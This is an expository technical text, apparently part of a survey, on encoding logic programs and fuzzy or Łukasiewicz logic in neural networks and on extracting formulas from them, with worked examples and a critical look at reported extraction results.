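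Each hidden unit is one of the AND gates described earlier and is active exactly when its rule's antecedents hold. Each output unit is an OR gate and is active exactly when at least one rule for its atom is satisfied. One pass from input to output therefore computes T_P, and the feedback connections make the network apply it repeatedly. A fact has a hidden unit with no inputs and a threshold of −0.5, so the unit is always active.

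For the example program, the trace from an all-false start is:

| Pass | Inputs A, B, C | Hidden units for "C if A", "C if B", "A" | Outputs A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

The third pass changes nothing, and the stable state represents {A, C}. If the network starts with B and C true instead, it reaches the same state after one pass. B switches off because no rule supports it. C stays on in the first pass because B was true at the start, and A keeps it on after that.

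Hitzler and colleagues proved that a network without a hidden layer can't compute T_P for some programs, including some without negation. Their counterexample is "A if B; A if C and D; A if E and F". One step of their proof wrongly averages the weight of B with the weights of the other antecedents, although B is sufficient on its own and the others aren't. The theorem still holds, because the argument that KBANN needs separate units for the two "danger" rules also applies to {C, D} and {E, F}.

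The network has one hidden unit per rule and two units per atom, so its size is bounded by the size of the program. It computes T_P in two steps however many rules there are. Reaching the fixed point can take much longer, because a rule that depends on another rule's conclusion has to be applied in a later pass. In a chain where A₁ is a fact and each Aᵢ implies Aᵢ₊₁, every pass adds one atom, so a program of n rules takes about 3n steps, counting the feedback. If every second atom is a fact and implies the next one, the network needs only five steps for any n, because all the implications are applied in the same pass.

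### Programs that never settle

The network for the program "a if not a" has one hidden unit, with weight −1 and threshold −0.5. When a is 0, the weighted input is 0, which exceeds the threshold, so a becomes 1. The weighted input is then −1, which is below the threshold, so a becomes 0 again and the cycle repeats forever. The network computes T_P correctly, but T_P has no fixed point for this program.

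Negation isn't the only cause of oscillation, and a program with negation can have stable states. The starting state also matters:

| Program | All atoms false at the start | Other starting states |
|---|---|---|
| C if A; C if B; A | reaches {A, C} | reach {A, C} |
| a if not a | alternates | alternates |
| a if b; b if a | stays all false | {a, b} stays; {a} and {b} alternate |
| a if not b; b if not a | alternates with {a, b} | {a} and {b} each stay |
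| a if a and b | stays all false | reach all false |

For a program without negation, the network always reaches the least fixed point if it starts with all atoms false. It may not if it starts from another state. For example, under the program "a if b; b if a", a network that starts with both atoms true stays in that state, although both are false in the least fixed point.

Acyclic programs have this stronger guarantee. A program is acyclic if one can give each atom a whole-number level such that every consequent has a higher level than all its antecedents, including negated ones. Atoms at the lowest level may be facts but depend on no other atoms, so their values are correct after one pass. Atoms at the next level depend only on these, so their values are correct after two passes, and so on. The network therefore settles into the same state from any starting state.

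Hitzler and colleagues express this with distances. They define the distance between two interpretations as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the first level at which the two disagree. After one application of T_P, the interpretations also agree at level n, so the distance has at least halved. An operator that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor is a contraction. By Banach's contraction theorem, repeatedly applying a contraction on a complete space leads from any starting point to a single fixed point.

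They call a program strongly determined if some complete distance measure makes its T_P a contraction. For propositional programs, the network reaches the same stable state from every start if and only if the program is strongly determined. Acyclicity is sufficient for this but not necessary. In "a if a and b", the atom a depends on itself, but b has no rule, so b becomes false after one pass and a after the next. Acyclicity is more useful in practice because one can check it by looking at the rules.

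### CILP: the same network with trainable units

Gradient descent can't train step units, so Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) replaced them with differentiable units in CILP, the system they introduced in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. It keeps one hidden unit per rule and the feedback connections. For longer chains of rules, KBANN needs more layers, whereas CILP passes activations through the same three layers more times.

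As França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013) explain in *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks*, CILP's hidden and output units use the activation function

f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−βx)) − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. The slope β is normally 1. Connections for positive antecedents have weight W, those for negated antecedents have weight −W, and those from hidden to output units have weight W.

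Activations never reach exactly 1 or −1, so CILP needs a cutoff, A_min, between 0 and 1. An activation above A_min counts as true, one below −A_min counts as false, and anything in between is unknown. The weight W and the thresholds must be set so that whenever every input is either true or false, every output is too.

Consider a rule with k antecedents, all positive for simplicity. There are two borderline cases:

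- Every antecedent is only just true. The weighted input is kA_minW, and the unit should be active.
- One antecedent is only just false and the others are fully true. The weighted input is (k − 1 − A_min)W, and the unit should be inactive.

The best threshold is halfway between these values, at (1 + A_min)(k − 1)W/2. Each case is then at a distance of

½W[k(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1]

from the threshold. An output unit for an atom with μ rules has the same margin with μ in place of k, and its threshold is (1 + A_min)(1 − μ)W/2. Let m be the largest k or μ anywhere in the program. The margin is positive for every unit only if

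A_min > (m − 1)/(m + 1).

If A_min is lower than this, a rule with all its antecedents barely true can receive less input than one with a false antecedent, and no threshold can separate them. The margin must also be large enough for the activation function to push the output beyond A_min, which requires

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [m(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1].

With β = 1, these bounds give:

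| Largest number of antecedents in a rule, or of rules for an atom | A_min must exceed | Smallest W if A_min = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.5 |

Choosing A_min close to its lower bound requires large weights. For m = 5, reducing A_min from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the smallest allowed W from 4.2 to 17.3. One long rule also raises the weights of the whole network, because CILP uses the same W everywhere.

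The bounds stop activations from fading. If the inputs to a pass are clearly true or false, so are the outputs, which the feedback connections return as equally clear inputs. The network therefore matches T_P after any number of passes, whereas a KBANN network with its usual weights can lose a true conclusion within a few levels. CILP's activations cover twice the range of KBANN's, so a W of 4.2 corresponds to about 8.4 on KBANN's scale, roughly double KBANN's usual setting.

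### What training does to the guarantee

The proof assumes particular weights and thresholds, and training changes both. For example, the unit for "C if A and B" might have A_min = 0.9, W = 3.46 and a threshold of 3.29. If A and B are both 0.9, its output is 0.9, as required. If training reduces B's weight to 2 and changes nothing else, the output falls to 0.67, which counts as unknown. Even when A and B are both fully true, the output is only 0.80.

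Such a change may be needed to fit the examples, but the network no longer provably computes the original program, and it may not compute any program at all under the same cutoff. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn that further training may erase the encoded rules entirely, and that there is no mathematical guarantee that it will preserve even the relevant and useful ones.

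Training can also prevent the network from converging. If C depends on A and training strengthens a spare connection from C to the unit for a rule about A, the network gains a loop and could oscillate, even though the original program was acyclic.

One can repeat the borderline calculation for each unit with its trained weights. If every unit still turns clear inputs into clear outputs, the network computes the immediate-consequence operator of some program, and one can find that program by testing each unit's combinations of inputs. If some units fail, the network may still be accurate, but this method can no longer translate it exactly into true-or-false rules.

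Kurfess reports that in early tests on DNA classification problems, CILP's accuracy after training was comparable to or better than that of every other system Garcez and Zaverucha investigated.

### The definition of semantic encoding

CILP encodes a program by computing T_P, but other methods use energy functions or degrees of truth. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proposes a definition of "encoding" that covers all these methods. The definition applies to any set of sentences L in a logic, where a model of L is an interpretation that satisfies L. For logic programs, every fixed point of T_P counts as a model.

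The definition divides a network's units into visible units, which carry meaning, and hidden units, which don't. It also fixes how many updates count as one step, because a single update of all units may complete only part of a calculation. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a compact network for the example program in which one hidden unit computes "A or B" and passes the result to C. If only B and C are true at the start, C switches off after the first update because the hidden unit has not yet responded to B. After the second update, C is on again and the visible units agree with T_P.

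An encoding then has these components:

- **A class of permitted mappings, I.** The usual choice is neurons-as-atoms, in which the value of one visible unit determines the truth of one atom.
- **An encoding function, i.** This is the particular mapping chosen from I. It assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network, and must ignore the hidden units.
- **An aggregation function, Agg.** This combines the sets of interpretations from different states into one set. It is normally a union if each state represents complete models, and an intersection if each state provides only part of the information.

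Only the states that the network approaches in the long run count. These are its stable states and any states that it keeps returning to, and X_inf denotes the set of them. The interpretations that the network represents are

M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf}).

The network is a *neural model* of L if M_N is not empty and contains only models of L. It is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, a sentence follows from L exactly when it holds in every interpretation in M_N. The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N is exactly the set of models of L.

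Suppose L is "A or B" and a network always settles with A true and B false. The network is a neural model of L because that interpretation satisfies L, but it isn't a semantic encoding of L, because A holds in everything the network represents even though A does not follow from L.

A network can encode logical knowledge without settling into a single state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give a network of two units that eventually alternates between both on and both off from any starting state. It encodes "A and B have the same truth value" under neurons-as-atoms and union. The network for "a if not a" also alternates, but it can't encode that program because the program has no models. In ordinary propositional logic, the same network encodes "a or not a", because its two states cover both truth values of a.

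For logic programs, Odense and d'Avila Garcez proved that a network is a semantic encoding under union if each state represents one interpretation and three conditions hold:

1. Some state of the network represents each model of the program.
2. Both T_P and the network always converge to a fixed point.
3. One step of the network matches one application of T_P, or i(N(x)) = T_P(i(x)), where N(x) is the state that follows x.

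If x is a stable state, then N(x) = x, so i(x) = T_P(i(x)) and x represents a model. Conversely, if x represents a model, T_P leaves that model unchanged, so the network still represents it when it settles. CILP meets the third condition by construction, so it is a semantic encoding of any program for which T_P always converges.

They also addressed KBANN's lack of a soundness proof. They showed that feedforward networks with step units and positive weights are semantically equivalent to acyclic programs without negation, meaning that every such program has a network that encodes it and every such network encodes such a program. This result doesn't cover KBANN's sigmoid units.

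The definition doesn't always agree with the usual meaning of a program. Under neurons-as-atoms and union, the 1994 network for "a if b; b if a" doesn't meet the definition, because it can alternate between {a} and {b}, and neither is a model. Yet it gives the right answer whenever it starts with everything false. The network for "a if a" meets the definition, although it keeps whatever value a had at the start, and a is false in the least fixed point. The definition covers all starting states and all fixed points, so someone who wants only the least fixed point also has to specify the network's starting state.

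### Why the mapping needs restrictions

If any mapping is allowed, encoding becomes trivial. A network with a single stable state encodes any L if that state is mapped to the set of all models of L. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this with Hilary Putnam's argument that, under a suitable mapping, every physical system implements every automaton. In the follow-up, they cite John Searle's version, in which the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar.

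Treating neurons as atoms rules out most such tricks, but not all. A unit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means true. If 0 means true, the same unit computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is. A claim that a network encodes a rule is therefore incomplete without the mapping. According to the 2025 paper, nobody has yet found general conditions for a mapping to be relevant to the data a network learns from.

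### Right outputs from units that represent nothing

The hidden units in the 1994 construction each represent a rule. But a network can give the right outputs through hidden units that represent neither a rule nor a proposition. For the example program, keep A permanently on and B permanently off, as in the compact network. Replace its hidden unit with two units, u and v, that pass on their weighted inputs unchanged:

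u = 0.4A + 0.3B

v = 0.6A + 0.7B

C is active if u + v exceeds 0.5. Since u + v = A + B, C computes "A or B", and the network settles with A and C true and B false. Neither u nor v is simply on or off:

| A | B | u | v | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

With two updates per step, this network meets all three conditions of the theorem, so it is a semantic encoding of the program. The encoding function ignores hidden units, so what they represent does not matter.

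A semantic encoding guarantees which conclusions a network reaches, but not that any part of the network corresponds to a particular rule. Someone who wants to edit one rule, or read the rules from individual units, needs that correspondence too. In the 1994 network, deleting a hidden unit removes exactly one rule. Here, deleting u changes nothing, while deleting v replaces "C if A" and "C if B" with "C if A and B", which is not in the original program.

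The result is different if the missing proposition is an atom of the program. Suppose "danger" and "working hours" are facts, and the rules are "occupied if working hours and not holiday" and "evacuate if danger and occupied". A network could compute "evacuate" directly from danger, working hours and holiday, with no unit for "occupied". Its answer would be right, but under neurons-as-atoms it would not encode the program. Whether the mapping lets a missing atom be true or false or always treats it as false, M_N includes interpretations in which "occupied" is false, and these aren't models of the program. The network does encode a shorter program in which "evacuate if danger and working hours and not holiday" replaces the two rules.

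A more permissive mapping could calculate whether "occupied" is true from the units for working hours and holiday, and the network would then pass. But the mapping, rather than the network, would be applying the rule for "occupied".

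## Encoding rules as energy minima or as degrees of truth

The 1994 network and CILP apply rules from antecedents to consequents, treating every rule as binding and every proposition as either true or false. But many useful rules have exceptions, and many facts hold only to some degree. In the 1990s, Pinkas handled exceptions by giving each rule a penalty and having a network search for the state with the lowest total penalty. Castro and Trillas showed that suitable units compute the connectives of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1.

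### Penalties as an energy function

In penalty logic, each rule has a positive number that states the cost of breaking it. Here are three rules about a single animal, where B (bird), P (penguin) and F (flies) are each 1 if true and 0 if false:

| Rule | Penalty | Cost in a given state |
|---|---|---|
| bird implies flies | 1 | B(1 − F) |
| penguin implies not flies | 10 | 10PF |
| penguin implies bird | 10 | 10P(1 − B) |

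In ordinary logic, these rules contradict each other as soon as we add the fact "penguin", because the animal would both fly and not fly. Penalty logic instead prefers the state that breaks the cheapest rules. The total cost is

E = B + 10P − BF + 10PF − 10BP.

This is also the energy of a symmetric network, in which every connection has the same weight in both directions. If unit i has activation xᵢ and threshold θᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, the energy is

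E = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ θᵢxᵢ,

with each pair counted once. The weights are therefore the coefficients of the products with their signs reversed: 1 between bird and flies, −10 between penguin and flies, and 10 between bird and penguin. The thresholds are 1 for bird, 10 for penguin and 0 for flies.

The units update one at a time. Turning a unit on changes the energy by its threshold minus its weighted input, so a unit that is on only when its input exceeds its threshold never raises the energy by switching. A tie leaves the energy unchanged, but it can only switch a unit off, so ties can't produce a cycle. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually settle, unlike the network for "a if not a", which alternates forever.

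Now suppose we hold the penguin unit on:

| Bird | Flies | Energy | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | penguin implies bird |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | both penguin rules |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | bird implies flies |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | penguin implies not flies |

The bird unit receives 10 or 11, above its threshold of 1, and the flies unit receives −10 or −9, below its threshold of 0. The network therefore settles at "bird, does not fly" with energy 1, wherever it starts. If we instead hold the bird unit on and leave the penguin unit free, the network settles at "flies, not a penguin" with energy 0. Learning that the bird is a penguin overturns the conclusion that it flies. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) attributes it to the different penalty levels.

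The same survey reports that Pinkas proved a two-way equivalence in 1995: one can efficiently translate every penalty logic formula into a symmetric network, and every symmetric network back into penalty logic. A simple way to translate back is to turn each term of the energy into a formula. A positive weight becomes "both are true", a negative weight becomes "not both", and a positive threshold becomes "not this one". For the penguin network, this gives:

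- not bird (1)
- not penguin (10)
- bird and flies (1)
- not both penguin and flies (10)
- penguin and bird (10)

The total penalty of these formulas is 11 higher than E in every state, so they rank the states in the same order as the original rules. But only the rule that penguins don't fly is still recognisable. The weights preserve the ranking of states, and many different sets of rules can produce the same ranking.

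### Rules with two antecedents

The rule "C if A and B" with penalty 1 has the energy AB(1 − C) = AB − ABC. An ordinary connection joins only two units, so it cannot represent ABC, the product of three activations.

No other choice of weights among A, B and C can fix this. If an energy contains only single activations and products of pairs, its sum over the four states with an even number of active units equals its sum over the four states with an odd number. Seven of the eight states satisfy the rule, so all seven should have the same lowest energy. The two sums are then equal only if the eighth state, which breaks the rule, has that energy too.

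One solution is to allow connections among three or more units. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (2017) gives an example with two constraints, "A or B or not C" and "not A or not B or not C", each with penalty 1. Their combined energy is C − AC − BC + 2ABC, so the network needs a three-way connection with weight −2.

The alternative is a hidden unit h. For "C if A and B", a suitable energy is

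E = 2AB − 4Ah − 4Bh − Ch + 7h.

If h takes whichever value gives the lower energy, E is 1 when the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. The hidden unit has weights of 4 from A and B, a weight of 1 from C and a threshold of 7, so it is on exactly when A and B are both on. It is an AND gate for the rule's antecedents, like the ones in KBANN, and it switches C on through its connection to C.

Because connections work in both directions, the network can also run inference backwards. If A is true and C is false, B should be false, and the state with B and h both off has energy 0. But if B and h both start on, the energy is 1. Switching off B alone would raise it to 3, and switching off h alone would raise it to 2, so the network stays in a state that breaks the rule.

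### Local minima and Boltzmann machines

Such a state is a local minimum, meaning that no single change lowers the energy even though a better state exists. Local minima can also occur without hidden units, as with the rules "power implies light" (10), "light implies power" (10) and "power" (1). The energy is 0 with both units on, 1 with both off, and at least 10 with only one on. A network that starts with both off stays there, even though having both on would satisfy all three rules.

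Only the lowest minima of such a network's energy correspond to the models of the knowledge base, although Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe the correspondence without this restriction. The power-and-light network fails their definition of a semantic encoding because one of its stable states breaks a rule. Finding the lowest minimum is also difficult in general. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) notes that finding the assignment that best satisfies a set of formulas is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

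A Boltzmann machine can escape from local minima because its units switch on and off probabilistically. Each unit switches on with probability σ((weighted input − threshold)/T), where σ is the sigmoid function and T is the temperature. In the long run, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T). With the penguin unit held on, the network is in the state "bird, does not fly" 99.98% of the time at T = 1, but only 74% of the time at T = 5.

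A low temperature makes the best state more likely in the long run, but it can also make the network very slow to reach that state. In the power-and-light network at T = 1, the network spends only 27% of its time with both units off in the long run. But if it starts with both off and updates a randomly chosen unit at each step, it leaves that state only about once in 12,000 steps. A common compromise is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

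A restricted Boltzmann machine has connections only between visible and hidden units, so all the units of one kind can update at once. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* reports that a method called confidence rules relates sampling from these machines to searching for the truth assignments that best satisfy a set of formulas. Tran and d'Avila Garcez's Logical Boltzmann Machines extend the idea to every propositional formula. The formula must first be rewritten in strict disjunctive normal form, a series of "ands" joined by "or" in which at most one "and" can be true at a time. For example, "bird implies flies" becomes "(bird and flies) or not bird".

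Each conjunction then has its own hidden unit, which can be an AND gate like KBANN's with weights of 1 and −1. Turning the unit on lowers the energy by ½ if its conjunction holds and raises it otherwise. The lowest energy is therefore −½ for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other assignment. Multiplying the weights and thresholds by 2c turns this difference into a penalty of c.

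The strict form matters because it gives every assignment that satisfies the rule the same energy. If "C if A and B" were written as "not A, or not B, or C", an assignment that made all three parts true would have an energy of −1.5, and one that made a single part true would have −0.5. Minimizing the energy would favor the first, although both satisfy the rule. The strict version is "not A, or (A and not B), or (A and B and C)". A rule with k antecedents needs k + 1 hidden units in this form.

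### Łukasiewicz logic

Penalties measure how much it matters if a rule is broken, but each proposition is still true or false. In Łukasiewicz logic, a proposition can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its connectives are:

| Connective | Definition | Value for x = 0.7, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| not: ¬x | 1 − x | 0.3 |
| and: x ⊗ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
| or: x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| implies: x → y | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.9 |

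If all values are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary connectives. For values in between, repeating a proposition in a conjunction lowers the result, so 0.7 ⊗ 0.7 is 0.4. Small shortfalls from 1 also add up, so a conjunction of five propositions with value 0.8 has value 0.

All four definitions add and subtract truth values and then cut off the result at 0 or 1. A unit does the same if its activation function is the truncated identity,

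ψ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)),

where z is the weighted input minus the threshold. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction using Łukasiewicz Logics*, built an extraction method on this correspondence, which Castro and Trillas had established. Suppose a unit has p weights of 1, n weights of −1 and no others. Then:

- If the threshold is p − 1, the unit computes the conjunction (⊗) of its inputs, with the negatively weighted ones negated.
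- If the threshold is −n, it computes their disjunction (⊕), with the same inputs negated.

For example, a unit with input x₁ + x₂ − x₃ computes x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ ¬x₃ if its threshold is 1, and x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ ¬x₃ if its threshold is −1. Both results are exact for all inputs between 0 and 1. Unlike sigmoid units, these units don't need large weights to keep true and false apart, because inputs of exactly 0 or 1 always give an output of exactly 0 or 1.

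### A unit that is neither "and" nor "or"

The unit ψ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) has three positive weights and a threshold of 1. When its inputs are 0 or 1, it computes "at least two of three", the rule from the alarm example. It is neither a conjunction, which would need a threshold of 2, nor a disjunction, which would need a threshold of 0.

It nevertheless has an exact formula. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, use a lemma from earlier work that removes one input at a time. If t is the rest of the weighted input minus the threshold, then

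ψ(t + x₁) = (ψ(t) ⊕ x₁) ⊗ ψ(t + 1).

There are three cases to check:

- If t is at most −1, both sides are 0.
- If t is between −1 and 0, then ψ(t) is 0 and the right-hand side is x₁ ⊗ (t + 1), which equals max(0, x₁ + t).
- If t is above 0, then ψ(t + 1) is 1 and the right-hand side is ψ(t) ⊕ x₁, which equals min(1, t + x₁).

In our unit, t is x₂ + x₃ − 1. So ψ(t) is x₂ ⊗ x₃, ψ(t + 1) is x₂ ⊕ x₃, and the unit computes

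((x₂ ⊗ x₃) ⊕ x₁) ⊗ (x₂ ⊕ x₃).

For instance, with inputs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the unit outputs 0.5. The formula gives the same value, since x₂ ⊗ x₃ is 0, the first bracket is 0.6, the second is 0.9, and 0.6 ⊗ 0.9 is 0.5.

The unit ψ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which Leandro called "un-representable", can be represented exactly by replacing x₁ with ¬x₁ in the formula above. This works because −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ equals (1 − x₁) + x₂ + x₃ − 1, so the unit is the earlier one with its first input negated. Leandro's method misses this formula because it splits a unit into a chain of two-input units that uses each input only once. For this unit it produces three approximations, each of which is right in seven of the eight true-or-false cases. A unit that fails the threshold test can therefore still be represented exactly, though it may need a longer formula.

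The exact formula can be much longer, though. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that repeated use of the lemma gives at most 2ᵐ − 1 occurrences of variables, where m is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the three-input unit, the limit is 7, and the formula above has 5. For a unit with ten weights of 1 or −1, the limit is 1,023. An approximation that uses each input once may be easier to read, but its fidelity has to be measured because the logic doesn't guarantee it.

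### From whole networks to formulas

McNaughton's theorem of 1951 shows that a function from n truth values to one truth value has a Łukasiewicz formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients.

Many modern networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, z), which also produces continuous functions made of linear pieces. Zhang and Bölcskei use this to translate a ReLU network with integer weights, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, into a formula:

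1. Replace each ReLU unit with truncated units. If a unit's value can reach 2.5, for example, three units computing ψ(z), ψ(z − 1) and ψ(z − 2) add up to the same value.
2. Use the lemma to find a formula for each truncated unit.
3. Substitute the formulas of one layer into those of the next.

For example, a network's output might rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then fall back to 0 at x = 1. For this network, the method gives the formula (x ⊕ x) ⊗ ¬(x ⊗ x). In two-valued logic the formula would simplify to "x and not x", which is never true, but here it is completely true at x = ½. A reader who takes the symbols as ordinary "and" and "or" would miss everything the network does between 0 and 1.

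The layout of the network also affects the length of the formula. Applying this function s times in a row gives a zigzag with 2ˢ linear pieces. The formula extracted from the deep network has length 4ˢ, so five applications give 1,024 occurrences of x. For a network that computes the same zigzag with a single hidden layer, the formula's length grows doubly exponentially in s. The deep network's formula is shorter because it keeps the repeated structure.

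Two different formulas can thus describe the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, proved that, excluding certain degenerate networks, two ReLU networks with integer weights compute the same function exactly when the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. Rewriting formulas can therefore explain, in principle, every case in which such networks behave identically despite having different weights or numbers of layers.

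Trained weights are rarely integers, and plain Łukasiewicz formulas can't express a function such as x/3. Rational Łukasiewicz logic adds operators that divide a truth value by a whole number, and a further extension multiplies by real numbers. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) also removes the restriction that activations must lie between 0 and 1. It scales the interval [−k, k] to [0, 1] and shows that ReLU networks with rational weights then match Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every rational truth value. These constants serve as the network's weights and biases.

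In *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, Preto and Finger (2026) keep the plain connectives but add auxiliary propositions. To express x/3, they introduce a proposition z and require that z ⊕ z ⊕ z has the same value as x. This fixes z at x/3 unless x = 1, when any z of at least ⅓ meets the requirement. They therefore add a proposition u that must equal ¬(u ⊕ u), which gives it the value ⅓, and require that z implies u. Then z can't exceed ⅓, so it always equals x/3.

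Auxiliary propositions also keep the formula from growing too large. In Zhang and Bölcskei's method, a ReLU unit whose value can reach 1,000 becomes 1,001 truncated units, even though 1,000 takes only ten binary digits to write. Preto and Finger instead divide the unit's weights and bias by its maximum value and multiply its outgoing weights by the same amount. In one of their examples, the hidden unit max(0, x₁ − x₂ + ½), which can reach 3/2, becomes the truncated unit ψ(⅔x₁ − ⅔x₂ + ⅓), and its outgoing weight is multiplied by 3/2. The network keeps the same number of units, and each unit's output has its own proposition, which later formulas can use instead of repeating the unit's whole formula.

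Preto and Finger proved that the resulting set of formulas grows only polynomially with the size of the network. In tests on random networks with 500 hidden units, their program took less than five seconds on average. The program rounds weights to fractions of limited size, so its output is exact only up to that rounding. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to read large formulas, so the formulas are mainly useful for checking a network's properties automatically.

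### Training towards integer weights

Another way to get readable formulas is to train the network until its weights are −1, 0 or 1, which Leandro calls crystallization. The original method repeatedly applied a smooth form of rounding during training, which moves a weight of 0.9 to 0.976 and one of 0.1 to 0.024 but leaves 0.5 where it is. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compares three methods:

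- **Levenberg–Marquardt with residual connections.** Levenberg–Marquardt is a training algorithm that uses an estimate of the error's curvature to choose its steps. The new version corrects a fault in the original that could make the steps far too large.
- **Straight-through estimation.** The network computes with rounded weights, but training adjusts the unrounded values behind them as if no rounding had taken place.
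- **Proximal regularization.** The later part of training adds two penalties. One pushes weights towards 0, and the other, w²(1 − w²), is zero when w is −1, 0 or 1.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The unit that merges the two has two weights of 1, so it computes "and" if its threshold is 1 and "or" if its threshold is 0. Any other integer threshold makes its output constant. Leandro proves that this holds for any inner-layer weights, but the proof covers only the merging unit and assumes that the inner layer outputs truth values between 0 and 1. Extracting the whole formula still requires the inner layer to crystallize. The connections seemed to help in practice. On heart disease data, Levenberg–Marquardt reached integer weights in nine of ten trials with them and in none of ten without them.

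A network can reach integer weights without encoding the right formula. When Leandro generated data from x₁ ⊗ (x₃ → x₆), Levenberg–Marquardt recovered the formula exactly in one of ten trials. For (x₄ → x₆) ⊗ (x₆ → x₂), it succeeded in five.

The next table gives the average accuracy over ten trials on six standard datasets. The "constant" column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer. Its values come from the class balance for MONK-1 and from the proximal networks for the other five datasets, where Leandro reports that those networks gave the same answer for every input. The last column counts the Levenberg–Marquardt trials that reached integer weights, which the other two methods reached in every trial.

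| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Proximal | Constant | Integer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 66.0% | 6/10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 9/10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 7/10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 7/10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 52.8% | 10/10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% | 57.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0/10 |

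These results are weak. On four of the six datasets, the best method beat always giving the same answer by less than four percentage points or not at all. The Levenberg–Marquardt figure for breast cancer comes from networks that never reached integer weights, so it doesn't describe any formula.

The Mushroom result is surprising because Leandro's original paper reported a short formula with 98.9% accuracy on a dataset of the same name. However, a separate step had first reduced the 111 inputs to a few relevant ones, and Leandro reported no separate test set. The datasets also seem to differ, since the original had 8,124 mushrooms and the new one has 12,374 cases. Choosing the inputs first may explain the different results, but we can't tell from these experiments.

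Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five of the 22 inputs and is reportedly 85.0% accurate on 61 patients. It came from a proximal trial, yet all ten proximal trials in the main comparison scored exactly 60.0%. The reported accuracy also fits 60 patients better than 61, because 51 correct out of 60 is 85.0% and no whole number out of 61 gives that percentage. The formula may come from a separate run, but until someone reproduces the result, it is poor evidence that the method finds medically useful rules.

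### Did the network recover the MONK-3 rule?

Leandro's main example of exact extraction is MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots with six attributes. In one Levenberg–Marquardt trial, the network crystallized after six iterations into

¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour),

with an accuracy of 97.2%. Leandro states that this captures the true rule and attributes the remaining 2.8% to errors deliberately added to the labels.

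The true rule is known, because Thrun and colleagues defined the problem in 1991. A robot belongs to the class if at least one of these conditions holds:

- its jacket is green and it is holding a sword
- its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal

The extracted formula includes attributes without their values, but the network's inputs stand for individual values such as "blue". If the two inputs are "octagonal body" and "blue jacket", the formula is exactly the second condition and omits the first.

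This omission accounts for all the errors. The six attributes have 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 possible values, which gives 432 robots, and the test set contains each of them once. The formula is wrong only for robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. The other three attributes can vary, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 such robots, and the formula is right for the other 420, or 97.2%. Mislabeled examples can't explain these errors, because the standard problem has them only in the training set.

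The network thus recovered one of the rule's two conditions. The formula may well describe that network exactly, but it is not the rule that generated the data. This trial was also unusually good. All ten trials reached integer weights, but their average accuracy was only 71.4%, so most of them must have crystallized into considerably worse formulas.

### Fuzzy rules and radial-basis networks

Degrees of truth also appear in fuzzy rule systems, which usually combine them by multiplication instead of ⊗. A typical rule is "if the temperature is about 70 and the humidity is about 30, set the fan to 0.8". The truth of "about 70" is highest at 70 and falls away on both sides, often along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. For a temperature x, a humidity y and a common width s, the two antecedents together have the strength

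e^(−(x − 70)²/2s²) · e^(−(y − 30)²/2s²) = e^(−[(x − 70)² + (y − 30)²]/2s²).

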